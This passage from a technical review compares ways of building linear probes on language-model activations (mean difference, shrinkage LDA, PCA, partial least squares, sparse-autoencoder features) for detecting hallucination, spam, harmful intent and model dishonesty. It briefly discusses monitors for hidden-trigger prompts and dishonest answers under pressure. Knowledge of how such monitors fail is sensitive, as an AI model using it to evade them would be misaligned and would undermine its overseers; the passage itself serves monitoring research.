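For a loud concept, whitening with 20 labels ruins a probe that would otherwise be nearly perfect. For a quiet concept, no method works with 20 labels, but the whitened probe is clearly the best with 2,000. Shrinkage is a compromise that performs tolerably in most cases.

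*Concepts Whisper* (2026) provides some evidence, from 17 models, about which case is more typical of language models. It compares concept directions with the covariance of the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's final activations into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The concept directions lay mainly in the low-variance part of this covariance, whether they came from mean differences, linear probes or sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into many rarely active features). If the same holds for the covariance of the activations, methods that ignore covariance will miss much of the signal for many concepts. But a direction can have low variance in one covariance matrix and high variance in the other.

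### Lee and colleagues on hallucinated answers

Lee and colleagues compared δ, shrinkage LDA and penalized logistic regression on the same activations. They used base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B and three datasets, TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The models read ready-made factual and hallucinated answers instead of writing their own. Each probe used the standardized activation at the last token, and the test scores came from five-fold cross-validation. Answer length alone predicted the label poorly, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61.

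| Probe | Mean AUROC over nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |
| Whitening, then L2 logistic regression | 0.790 |
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage LDA (Ledoit–Wolf) | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| L2 logistic regression, C = 0.001 | 0.952 |

The L2 logistic probe beat δ in every combination, by 0.09 to 0.16. Since the activations were standardized, this δ already amounts to diagonal LDA on the raw activations, so unequal variances cannot explain the gap. Correlations between coordinates are the likeliest reason. (The paper labels the δ scores "Fisher", but they do not include the factor Σ⁻¹ that defines Fisher's method.)

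Whitening did worse than δ alone, which fits the argument about effective dimension. A training fold had about 3,300 to 16,000 examples, or roughly one to four per dimension. At that ratio, the estimated covariance has many eigenvalues at or near zero, and whitening magnifies the corresponding directions.

The drop in AUROC to 0.499 after removing δ, which Lee and colleagues cite, is weak evidence for their conclusion that the hallucination signal is overwhelmingly a shift in the mean. By the theorem about equal class means, no linear predictor can beat a constant on expected loss once the true δ is gone, whatever the covariance.

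The inference fails because a direction that is useless alone can be valuable as a correction. In the two-coordinate example, removing δ leaves only coordinate 2, which has the same distribution in both classes, so detection falls to chance. Yet including coordinate 2 raises accuracy from 69 to 95 percent.

The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 better shows how much δ contributes. If the scores are Gaussian, these AUROCs correspond to class means 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations apart, so projecting onto δ achieves a little under 60 percent of the L2 logistic probe's separation.

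Shrinkage LDA closes 73 percent of that gap, from which they also infer that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating a covariance. The improvement does show that correlations matter. The cause of the remaining 0.032 is less clear; they attribute it to non-Gaussian structure or to some selection of features by the L2 penalty. Logistic regression without a penalty also beat shrinkage LDA, which suggests that a linear method can do better than the LDA probe did.

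Too little shrinkage might explain part of the difference. With about 3,300 standardized examples, C = 0.001 gives a logistic penalty of 0.3, which corresponds to adding about 1.2τ to the covariance. This is close to the λ = τ that Sadeghi and Becker found best. The Ledoit–Wolf formula with an effective dimension of 50 would add only 0.015τ, about eighty times less. The effective dimension is an assumption and the correspondence between the methods is approximate, but tuning α for AUROC would be an easy way to test this explanation.

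### Hundreds of examples per dimension

Bhandari and colleagues tested the claim about covariance estimation with far more data. They had Gemma-2-2b, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B answer trivia questions, then appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and took the activation at that word. The probe had to detect whether the appended word matched the answer's correctness. All four combinations of word and correctness were equally common, so neither the answer alone nor the word alone predicted the label.

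The full training sets had 643,000 examples for Gemma and 1.22 million for each of the other models, which is 280 to 600 examples per dimension. For Llama and Qwen, plain LDA was also fitted to 20,000 examples. The table gives test AUROCs at the layer that did best on validation data. The nonlinear probe is a neural network with three small hidden layers.

| Probe | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
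| Plain LDA, 20,000 examples | – | 0.557 | 0.599 |
| Plain LDA, all examples | 0.711 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| LDA with tuned shrinkage, all examples | 0.712 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| Nonlinear probe, all examples | 0.759 | 0.687 | 0.732 |

More data helped LDA, as the claim predicts, but the accuracy formula for plain LDA suggests that errors in the covariance were only a small part of the problem. If Llama's full-data result is close to the best LDA can achieve, M is about 0.4, and the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.55 for 20,000 examples, near the observed 0.557. In this calculation, errors in the covariance reduce the separation between the classes by only 8 percent, while errors in δ, which the inverse covariance spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, reduce it by more than half.

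Shrinkage changed almost nothing on the full training sets. The Ledoit–Wolf coefficient was between 0.00002 and 0.00008, and the results matched those of plain LDA to within 0.001. Such a small effect is expected with so many examples, and it is little evidence of how shrinkage would perform on smaller training sets. Bhandari and colleagues did not apply shrinkage to the 20,000-example subsample, where it could have helped more.

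Correlations between coordinates were still essential. Increasing α to 1, which turns this version of LDA into diagonal LDA and so ignores those correlations, lowered validation AUROCs from between 0.61 and 0.77 to between 0.52 and 0.65. The raw mean difference reached only 0.66 for Gemma, 0.55 for Llama and 0.54 for Qwen.

The tiny coefficients also suggest a low effective dimension. Rearranging the approximation for α gives a value between about 6 and 50 for their standardized activations, compared with a d of 2,048 to 3,072. This may be partly because every activation comes from one of just two words, "True" or "False", so the difference between them accounts for much of the variance.

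The nonlinear probe stayed 0.05 to 0.10 ahead of LDA, and with so many examples, poor covariance estimates are unlikely to explain the gap. Lee and colleagues, however, found a difference of at most 0.002 between a neural network and penalized logistic regression. The way Bhandari and colleagues constructed their labels may explain the disagreement. A model might represent the correctness of the answer along one direction and the appended word along another. Because the label depends on whether the two match, both classes would then have the same mean and no linear probe would do better than chance, but a nonlinear probe could combine the two directions. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their nonlinear probes may be doing this. If so, the gap reflects the probe's ability to compare two signals and is not evidence that the model represents correctness nonlinearly.

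### Shrinkage with two to ten labels per class

The smallest training sets in these experiments had about 3,300 examples for Lee and colleagues and 20,000 for Bhandari and colleagues. Neither result establishes whether shrinkage LDA beats δ with 20 labels, when the error in δ may be so large that the covariance hardly matters.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) comes closer. It compares ways of inverting a covariance inside HERALD, which detects harmful intent from activations, and reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On three models, the raw inverse scored 60 to 64, the diagonal approximation 85 to 88, and both Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and a fixed addition to the diagonal 86 to 89. Replacing the raw inverse with the diagonal approximation therefore added more than 20 points, and modeling correlations added only about one more. In the low-data test, the raw inverse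 scored 52, the diagonal 78, Ledoit–Wolf 80 and the fixed addition 82. The paper recommends Ledoit–Wolf for scarce data, although the fixed addition is simpler and scored higher in this test.

Qu used even fewer labels, between two and ten per class, on four text-classification tasks with 4 to 150 classes. The inputs were embeddings, single vectors that specialized models produce to represent a whole text. Two of the three embedding models, MiniLM and BGE-large, are encoders that process text in both directions. The third, E5-Mistral, is an ordinary language model that its developers adapted to produce embeddings, so it is the most similar to the models researchers usually probe.

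Qu compared shrinkage LDA with logistic regression and with assigning each text to the nearest class mean, which for two classes is the mean-difference probe with a midpoint threshold. Cross-validation within the few labeled examples set the logistic penalty. (An earlier version of the experiment had used the default C = 1, which lowered the logistic probe's accuracy by three to four points.) These are the accuracies for 77 kinds of banking query with five labels each:

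| Method | MiniLM (d = 384) | BGE-large (d = 1,024) | E5-Mistral (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 76.8% | 84.6% | 60.2% |
| Tuned logistic regression | 79.7% | 85.4% | 72.0% |
| Shrinkage LDA | 77.1% | 82.1% | 76.0% |

The pattern for the two larger models held across tasks and label counts. In all 16 settings on E5-Mistral, shrinkage LDA beat the nearest class mean, by 7.1 points on average, and the tuned logistic probe, by 3.1 points. On BGE-large, it lost to the nearest class mean in all 16 settings.

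Qu noticed the difference between models after running the first comparison, so the follow-up tests used criteria fixed in advance. Reducing E5-Mistral's embeddings to 1,024 dimensions did not remove the advantage, which suggests that it comes from the shape of the covariance rather than the number of dimensions. At least for a closely related method on the banking task, the extra benefit on E5-Mistral also shrank as labels increased.

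Shrinkage can therefore help with very few labels per class, but these results depend partly on having many classes. Qu pooled the deviations from all the class means into one covariance, so five labels for each of 77 classes supplied 308 independent deviations. Two classes with five labels each would supply eight. The tasks with fewer classes are closer to the two-class case, and their results are mixed. On a task with six question types and 12 to 60 labels in total, shrinkage LDA matched or beat the tuned logistic probe in all 12 settings. On a task with four news topics and 8 to 40 labels, it did so in five of 12 settings, four of them on E5-Mistral.

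## The case for reducing the number of dimensions first

Dimensionality reduction discards most directions of the activations before the probe is fitted, whereas shrinkage keeps every direction and adjusts how much each one counts. If a researcher picks five directions without looking at the labels, a probe restricted to them can fit only about 3 percent of the possible labelings of 20 examples, while a probe with all 4,096 can fit every one. Discarding directions removes a lot of noise, but it helps only if the remaining ones still encode the concept.

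### PCA followed by logistic regression

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. A PCA probe takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation m from every example. Researchers often standardize the coordinates as well.
2. Find the unit vector along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular one with the most remaining variance, and so on up to k vectors. Stack them as the rows of a k × d matrix W.
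3. Replace each activation x with the k numbers z = W(x − m).
4. Fit logistic regression to these k numbers, which gives weights v and a constant c.

The outcome is still a linear probe on the original activations, with

$$w=W^{\top}v,\qquad b=c-w\cdot m$$

*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses this conversion for probes trained on 64 components. The conversion leaves the scores unchanged, and w has no component outside the chosen subspace.

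The number of components kept, k, has to be well below the number of labeled examples. After centering, 20 examples have at most 19 principal components, so keeping all 19 discards none of the variation among the examples, and the probe can still fit any labeling.

### A hard cutoff in place of gradual shrinkage

The difference between PCA and an L2 penalty is easiest to see with least squares. PCA multiplies the unpenalized fit by 1 along the first k principal directions and by 0 along the rest. Ridge regression multiplies it by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is the variance along the direction. *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (2025) calls the first thresholding and the second shrinkage. The table compares them on the same made-up spectrum as before, with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

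| Rank of direction | Variance | PCA, k = 20 | Ridge, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.02 |

The two settings are about equally strong overall. The sum of the squared factors, which governs the stability of a ridge fit, is 20 for PCA and about 19 for ridge. But only ridge can make some use of a concept at rank 100.

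*Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) describes ridge regression as a smooth but crude relaxation of regression on principal components that may do significantly worse on some data. Ridge has the advantage when part of the signal lies in components that PCA would discard; otherwise, PCA does.

Cutting to a k close to n can be worse than not cutting at all, because it brings the probe to the error peak. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyze PCA followed by unpenalized least squares on n labels. In their model the variance is equal in all directions except one. The fit then amplifies noise by the factor

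$$\frac{\min(\gamma,1)}{|\gamma-1|},\qquad \gamma=\frac{k}{n}$$

With 100 labels, the noise amplification is 0.11 for 10 components, 1 for 50 and 9 for 90, then falls to 1 for 200 and 0.11 for 1,000. Keeping 90 components therefore amplifies noise 81 times as much as keeping either 10 or 1,000. The fit with 1,000, however, recovers only about a tenth of any signal outside the dominant direction. An L2 penalty on the k weights flattens the peak in noise, so keeping one is sensible even after PCA.

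### Finding the directions without labels

PCA doesn't use labels, so a researcher can fit it on as many unlabeled activations as a model can produce. The labels are then needed only to fit the k weights, which in the best case helps a lot.

In the earlier case, with variance 1 in all 4,096 directions and class means 3 apart, a probe along the mean difference δ estimated from 20 labels is only 56 percent accurate. If we run PCA on 40,000 unlabeled activations, half of them positive, the top component has a cosine of 0.97 with the true δ, because the gap between the classes adds 2.25 to the variance in that direction. A probe along that component is about 93 percent accurate, and we need the labels only to choose its sign and threshold.

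This works because the concept is common in the pool. The concept adds variance of π(1−π)‖δ‖², where π is the share of positives. If only 1 percent of the 40,000 texts are positive, the extra variance is 0.09. The detection threshold, √(d/n), is about 0.32 here, so the top component contains almost no information about δ. The researcher would need more than 500,000 texts to bring the threshold below 0.09. Rarity therefore makes a covariance estimate from unlabeled data safer to use in LDA, but it also makes PCA on that data less likely to find the concept.

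*Watch the Weights* (2025) found this effect in practice, with prompts that contained a hidden trigger. The first two principal components separated these prompts from the others when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included 10. Monitoring for rare misbehavior is more like the case with 10 triggered prompts.

Njaradi and colleagues' theory leads to a rule for choosing k. When labels are few but unlabeled data are plentiful, keeping a few components is best. When both are scarce, PCA cannot find the right directions, so it is better to keep all the components. When there are many labels, there is little reason to drop any.

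They then probed Pythia language models for the sentiment of film reviews, and the results only partly matched the predictions. With 2,000 labels, models that had trained for longer did best with fewer components, as predicted, and with larger labeled sets accuracy rose steadily with k. But at about 100 labels, where the case for reduction should be strongest, the best k was high again. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the task and the dominant directions. Exact fits are also stable when k is far above n, which may have contributed. Across nine language tasks, corrupting some training labels lowered the best k, which fits the idea that PCA mainly protects against noise.

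### Variance is not relevance

PCA's main weakness is that the directions of greatest variance may not carry the concept. *Canonical thresholding for non-sparse high-dimensional linear regression* (2020) argues that PCA "blindly selects" the leading components, and proposes keeping those that contribute most to the outcome instead. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) uses the term "truncation bias" for the error caused by discarding components that help predict the outcome.

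Keeping only the top component lowers accuracy in the earlier two-coordinate example, where text length affects both coordinates and the concept affects only the first. For balanced classes, the top component points roughly along the sum of the coordinates, which mostly measures length. A probe restricted to it is 61 percent accurate, compared with 69 percent for plain δ. The discarded component holds only 7 percent of the variance, but a probe using it alone would be 91 percent accurate.

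In language models, Lee and colleagues found that the classes of factual and hallucinated answers lie 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along δ, yet δ accounts for less than 3 percent of the total variance. The concept therefore doesn't dominate the activations, but PCA could still find it. With about 4,000 dimensions, an average direction holds only 0.025 percent of the variance, so one with 3 percent would rank near the top. The bound is compatible with both a direction holding 3 percent, which would rank about fourth in the made-up spectrum, and one holding 0.1 percent, which would rank about 112th.

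On TruthfulQA, a probe on the top five principal components had an AUROC of 0.795, lower than the 0.82 of δ alone. A probe on the top 100 components reached 0.925, so a large part of the signal lay in components 6 through 100.

An L2 penalty has a milder version of the same bias. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) compared methods on three small regression problems and found that both ridge and PCA suppressed useful low-variance directions too strongly. In one simulated dataset, the twelfth component was the most important. Partial least squares found the useful low-variance directions but also included many useless ones.

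### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels to choose directions. Its first component is the unit vector u for which the projection u·x has the greatest covariance with the label. With labels of +1 and −1, this covariance works out as

$$\operatorname{cov}(u\cdot x,\,y)=2\pi(1-\pi)\,u\cdot\delta$$

which is largest when u points along δ. A PLS probe with one component is therefore the mean-difference probe.

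To get the next component, PLS fits a linear regression of each coordinate on the first component's score, subtracts the predictions, and computes the mean difference of what remains. In the two-coordinate example, the first component is coordinate 1 and the second is coordinate 2. Coordinate 2 has the same average in both classes, so a method that ranks coordinates by mean difference would not choose it. PLS chooses it because it co-varies with the first score. Together, the two components match LDA's 95 percent accuracy.

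In general, the first k components span the same space as

$$\delta,\ \hat\Sigma\delta,\ \hat\Sigma^2\delta,\ \dots,\ \hat\Sigma^{k-1}\delta$$

where Σ̂ is the estimated within-class covariance. Adding components takes the probe from δ toward full LDA. The weights of a strongly shrunk LDA probe are also close to a combination of δ and Σ̂δ, so PLS with a few components is a close relative of it, and k takes the place of λ.

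The small number of components makes PLS look more constrained than it is. Since δ alone can fit 20 random labels perfectly, one PLS component can too. The 3 percent figure for five directions assumes that the directions were chosen without using the labels, so it applies to PCA.

A researcher who runs PLS on all 20 examples before cross-validating will see near-perfect held-out accuracy even for random labels, because PLS has already used the held-out labels to choose its directions. The researcher has to refit PLS on the training examples in each fold, but can safely include the test activations when fitting PCA.

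### Lee and colleagues' comparison of PCA and PLS

Lee and colleagues fitted logistic regression to both kinds of component, using the same standardized activations as for their other probes. These AUROCs are averages over three models, and those in the right-hand column are also averages over three datasets.

| Input to the probe | TruthfulQA | All datasets |
|---|---|---|
| δ alone | 0.82 | 0.834 |
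| 2 PLS components | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| 100 principal components | 0.925 | 0.929 |
| 5 PLS components | 0.926 | 0.941 |
| All coordinates, L2 penalty | 0.940 | 0.952 |

Five PLS components did better than 100 principal components, so using the labels to choose directions helped. Neither method matched a penalized probe on all the coordinates. PCA added almost nothing as a regularizer here, since unpenalized logistic regression on all the coordinates scored 0.928. Reducing the input to 64 principal components also lowered the AUROC of a small neural network from 0.950 to 0.938 on the instruction-tuned versions of the models.

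Lee and colleagues argue that improving on δ requires shrinkage in many dimensions and that two are not enough. In their own results, however, adding a second PLS component to δ closes 64 percent of the gap to the penalized probe, and five components close 91 percent. But the second component is a weighted mixture of many principal directions, so its success doesn't mean that only two directions of the activations matter.

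All of these probes had thousands of training examples, and reduction helps least with that much data. In a separate test with smaller training sets, PLS with three components beat logistic regression trained on all coordinates when there were 200 examples or fewer, but did worse with 500 or more. This is the best evidence here that reduction helps when labels are scarce.

It is less clear that reduction beats a *tuned* penalty. Lee and colleagues do not mention re-tuning the penalty for the smaller training sets. A stronger penalty would have moved the full probe toward δ, the first PLS component, and might have closed the gap.

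Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for PLS in *The Confidence Manifold*. They trained probes to tell correct from incorrect answers in 11 models, mostly on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. In every model, performance peaked with two to eight PLS components and declined as more were added. In GPT-2, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three components to 0.62 with 32. PLS components outperformed the raw mean difference by 0.057 on average.

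They conclude that the correctness signal itself has two to eight dimensions. The decline is better evidence of overfitting than of the signal's dimension, because later PLS components increasingly fit noise in the training labels. With more labels, the peak might well move to a higher k.

Cho and colleagues also compared a logistic probe on Qwen2-7B with a simpler rule that picks the class with the nearer mean in the PLS subspace. The two scored within half a point of each other with up to 100 labels, and the simpler rule was 1.2 to 1.5 points ahead at 200 and 400. But the logistic probe used C = 0.1 throughout. For 3,584 standardized coordinates, that is about 90 times the value at which the penalty matches the average curvature of the loss, so the probe was only weakly regularized.

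### How many components are enough

There is no standard value of k. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) used validation data to choose 128 components for two Qwen models and 512 for Llama, and also applied an L2 penalty. In some tasks k hardly matters. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports nearly identical performance with 100 components and with the full activations.

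Bhandari and colleagues ran the most detailed test, on Gemma-2-2b, whose activations have 2,304 coordinates. They projected the activations onto the k leading directions of the training data, without subtracting the mean first, and retrained their nonlinear probe for each k. They trained only on TriviaQA questions, so HaluEval and PopQA, which asks about obscure entities, were new to the probe. The table gives the share of the full probe's above-chance AUROC that remained at each k.

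| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 128 | 90% | 98% | 77% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 32 | 82% | 86% | 26% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | Not significant |

A researcher who looked only at TriviaQA might keep only 64 directions and lose almost half of the signal on PopQA without noticing. Some of the signal for obscure entities evidently lies in directions that vary little on TriviaQA, and PCA discards those directions first.

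With 643,000 training examples, a probe on all coordinates has little noise to remove, so the experiment measures the harm from truncation but provides almost no evidence about the benefit. With 20 labels, cutting to 64 directions, or far fewer, may help a probe more than it hurts. The result also comes from a single model and a nonlinear probe, so a linear probe could need a different number of directions.

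### Keeping the features that differ most

Selecting individual features also reduces the number of dimensions. The simplest version ranks the coordinates by the absolute difference between their class means, keeps the top k and fits a probe to those.

Like PLS, this uses the labels twice, so a coordinate can easily look useful by chance. Suppose there are ten positive and ten negative examples, and none of 4,096 independent coordinates carries the concept. The best-looking coordinate will still have class means about 1.6 standard deviations apart, which is as large as the real separation Lee and colleagues found along δ.

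Activations also seem to spread concepts over many coordinates. When Lee and colleagues used a sparsity penalty to select 100 coordinates, these gave an AUROC of 0.919, but 100 random ones gave 0.840, about the same as δ on all coordinates. Only four of the top 20 coordinates recurred across the five training folds. The chosen coordinates differed little from many others, and a different sample of examples would have produced a different list.

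Sparse autoencoders are meant to supply better features to choose from. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the activation from them. Nearly all the latents are zero for any given activation. The network trains on unlabeled activations. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognizable concept, so that a probe needs only a few latents.

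Kantamneni and Engels's group gives the selection rule explicitly. If Zⱼᵢ is the value of latent i on example j, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, keep the k latents with the largest

$$\left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j\in +}Z_{ji}-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j\in -}Z_{ji}\right|$$

and fit a logistic probe with an L1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight and sets many weights to zero. They used 16 latents for probes that were easy to interpret and 128 for better performance.

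Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the same rule as a regularization method. They monitored a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers and sentiment, using an autoencoder with 512,000 latents, of which about 64 could be active at each token. They took each latent's highest value in each passage, then kept the latents whose average differed most between classes. Keeping about 1,000 worked best at every training-set size, though the exact number mattered little. With the largest training set for harassment, even ten were competitive.

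Choosing 1,000 latents cannot have prevented overfitting by itself. The harassment task had at most roughly 1,200 balanced training examples, so smaller training sets had fewer examples than latents, and the probe could still fit them perfectly. The penalty on the probe must have prevented much of the overfitting.

Sparsity gives some protection against selecting features that separate the examples by chance. With 64 of 512,000 latents active per token, a typical latent would be active at least once in about 1 percent of 80-token passages, if latents fired independently. With ten positives and ten negatives, about 50 irrelevant latents would by chance be active in exactly three positives and no negatives. The expected number active in exactly five positives and no negatives is only 0.01, so a latent with that pattern is probably relevant. Selecting by the size of the mean difference doesn't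 require a latent to be active in several positives, so one very large value can put it near the top of the list.

### When the top component is the probe

Some researchers use PCA differently, taking the top principal component itself as the probe's direction. This assumes that the concept is the main source of variation in the activations. When PCA is only a preparatory step, the labels determine the weights on the k components.

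In linear artificial tomography (LAT), the prompt is meant to make that assumption true. Tillman and Mossing tested a version in which the prompt asks the model whether the passage contains, for example, harassment. They took each training example's activation at the last token, computed the differences between all pairs of activations, and used the top principal component of those differences. They used the labels only to choose the component's sign.

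With few examples, LAT did about as well as a logistic probe on the same prompted activations. With more examples, LAT leveled off at a lower accuracy than reading the model's yes-or-no answer, while the logistic probe kept improving. Extra examples make the estimate of the top component more precise, but that component still won't match the concept if most of the variance comes from something else.

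Restricting the pairs to one positive and one negative example brought little or no improvement. For balanced classes, the differences between all pairs have covariance 2Σ + ½δδᵀ. Pairs from opposite classes, in random order, give 2Σ + δδᵀ, which only doubles the weight of the concept. If every difference is positive minus negative, the average difference is δ. Standard PCA software subtracts this average, so the top component then describes only variation within the classes.

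## What comparisons at different numbers of labels show

Several studies have trained both a regularized probe and the mean-difference direction δ on the same activations, then tested them on examples like the training data. The regularized probe usually does better with thousands of labels, sometimes by a lot. With a few hundred, which one does better depends on the concept. Researchers have tested many kinds of probe with fewer than ten positive examples, but they have not compared plain δ with a logistic probe that has a well-chosen penalty.

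### Penalties, thresholds and scaling

Two probes can score differently for reasons that have little to do with whether class means are enough. One such reason is an untuned penalty. On Gao and colleagues' CommonClaim data, logistic regression scored lower than δ at the default C = 1 but higher after tuning.

The threshold matters whenever a study reports accuracy. The usual threshold for δ is the score of the point midway between the two estimated class means. With n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, this threshold is too high by an average of

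$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_+}-\frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

An error in the positive mean changes both the direction and the midpoint. These two changes multiply instead of averaging out, and the resulting bias disappears only when the classes are the same size.

In the earlier example, activations have variance 1 in each of 50 directions and the class means are 3 apart. If the probe is trained on 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, new positives score about 4.5 on average and new negatives about −4.5, so a sensible threshold is 0. The midpoint rule sets it at about 8.3, and the probe then catches only 23 percent of positives, even though its AUROC is about 0.90. Moving the threshold to 0 without changing the probe's direction raises the detection rate to 81 percent and the false alarm rate from under 1 percent to 19 percent.

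In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) set the threshold of a mean-difference probe so that it would flag 5 percent of the harmless prompts in one dataset. The probe then flagged 27 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, many of which look dangerous. When they reset the threshold using XSTest's safe prompts, false alarms fell to about 5 percent, and the probe still caught 86 percent of the unsafe prompts.

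Preprocessing can also produce a gap. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* standardizes the activations for logistic regression but not for δ, as do Gao and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues. In the earlier example with one very large coordinate, δ was 26 points less accurate on raw activations than it would have been on standardized ones. But scaling doesn't explain every gap. In Bhandari and colleagues' data, the diagonal version of LDA, which amounts to a standardized mean difference, did no better than raw δ.

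The choice of solver can also affect the probe's direction. Alpman and Altun point out that liblinear, one of scikit-learn's solvers, penalizes the constant b along with the weights. A very strong penalty therefore keeps b near zero, so every example gets the same weight. If the classes are unequal in size and the activations are uncentered, the probe then points in the direction of the first gradient descent step, which can be far from δ. Giving the two classes equal total weight fixes the problem.

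### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied the smallest numbers of positives. Their two tasks were detecting spam in Enron emails using Gemma-2-9B and detecting dishonesty in Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK benchmark, where a model is first asked a neutral question and then pressured to give a different answer. They kept only examples where the model evidently knew the right answer, so that the probes would not just detect ignorance.

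The study tested 13 probes. Twelve paired one of three scoring methods with one of four ways of merging the activations of a text's tokens (the mean, the maximum, the last token or a softmax-weighted sum). The scoring methods were logistic regression on activations, logistic regression on 1,024 sparse-autoencoder (SAE) latents, and comparison with the two class means. The thirteenth was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

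The main question was whether extra negatives help. Each probe was trained either on equal numbers of both classes or on the same positives with all available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes. Recall is the share of positives a probe catches when it flags 1 percent of negatives.

| Positives | Task | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall |
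|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Spam | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| 1–10 | Dishonesty | 0.055 | 0.034 |
| 50–150 | Spam | 0.000 | 0.015 |
| 50–150 | Dishonesty | 0.007 | 0.041 |

The AUROC gains are about what one would expect from averaging. The noise in δ depends on 1/n₊ + 1/n₋, so adding even unlimited negatives to a balanced training set can help at most about as much as doubling the set. In the example with 50 directions, unlimited negatives would raise the AUROC of δ by an average of 0.046 over one to ten positives, and by 0.005 at 50. The example is made up, so its close match with the spam result is partly luck.

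On text-message spam, a kind of spam the probes were not trained on, the gain for one to ten positives was only 0.012, and recall fell slightly.

For the main results, Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the logistic penalty at C = 1 because they did not want to hold out any of the few positives. They also weighted the classes equally. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 292 unweighted examples. This has the same effect on the positives' part of the loss as raising C from 1 to 292, so the penalty can do little to stop the probe from fitting the three positives almost perfectly.

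They also tried values of C from 0.001 to 10,000, and in one version they chose C using a separate balanced pool of labeled examples. These extra labels do not count toward the one to ten positives in the results. Choosing C this way simulates an expert who studies the few real cases closely and picks good settings by hand.

The closest relative of δ in the study is the comparison with class means, which uses the score

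$$\cos(x,m_+)-\cos(x,m_-)$$

This is the same as scaling the activation x and the two class means to length 1, then taking the dot product of x with the difference between the means. If the means had equal lengths before scaling, that difference points exactly along δ. Dividing by the length of x can still change the ranking of examples, because their activations differ in length. Tyagi and Heimersheim say they would like to test plain mass-mean and LDA probes in future work. Their averages over the five best probes measure the value of extra negatives, but don't show whether logistic regression or a class-mean probe is better with three positives.

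When there are only a few training activations, nearly perpendicular to each other and split into classes of similar size, even a weakly penalized logistic probe points almost along δ, so there is reason to expect little difference. With thousands of negatives, logistic regression can move much further from δ.

### Synthetic positives and larger models

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write new spam emails modeled on the one to ten real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 for the five best probes, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probes, tripling worked best. With ten or twenty times the original number, performance got worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated text, and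 when they checked the generated emails by hand, they found that some were very similar.

Heavy use of synthetic emails hurt the class-mean comparison badly, while SAE probes kept improving and ordinary linear probes leveled off. The damage to the class means is easy to work out. Suppose the generated emails share a style that shifts their activations by a vector s. If the set has u positives for every real one, the positive mean shifts by

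$$\left(1-\frac{1}{u}\right)s$$

The shift is half of s when the set doubles and 95 percent of s when it grows twentyfold. Adding more generated emails reduces the random error in the mean but makes the shift larger. A probe that uses plain δ would have the same problem.

The last experiment compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on the spam task. Larger models generally needed fewer positives for the same performance, with some exceptions. Larger Qwen3 models also have longer activation vectors, so if the raw dimension d determined how many labels a probe needs, they should have needed more. Perhaps larger models represent spam more distinctly, or their effective dimension grows more slowly than d. The result is mildly encouraging for monitoring more capable models with few examples, but spam is an easy concept for any modern model.

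### Tens of labels

Kantamneni and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes. They collected 113 two-class datasets on subjects that include front-page headlines, logical entailment and the occupations of famous people. They trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset they used 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and tested on an average of 1,945 other examples. They compared five baselines:

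- logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C between 0.00001 and 100,000
- PCA with up to 100 components, followed by logistic regression without a penalty
- a nearest-neighbor classifier
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each method and kept the one with the best validation AUROC. With only two or three examples, they had too few to hold any out for validation, so they chose by training AUROC instead.

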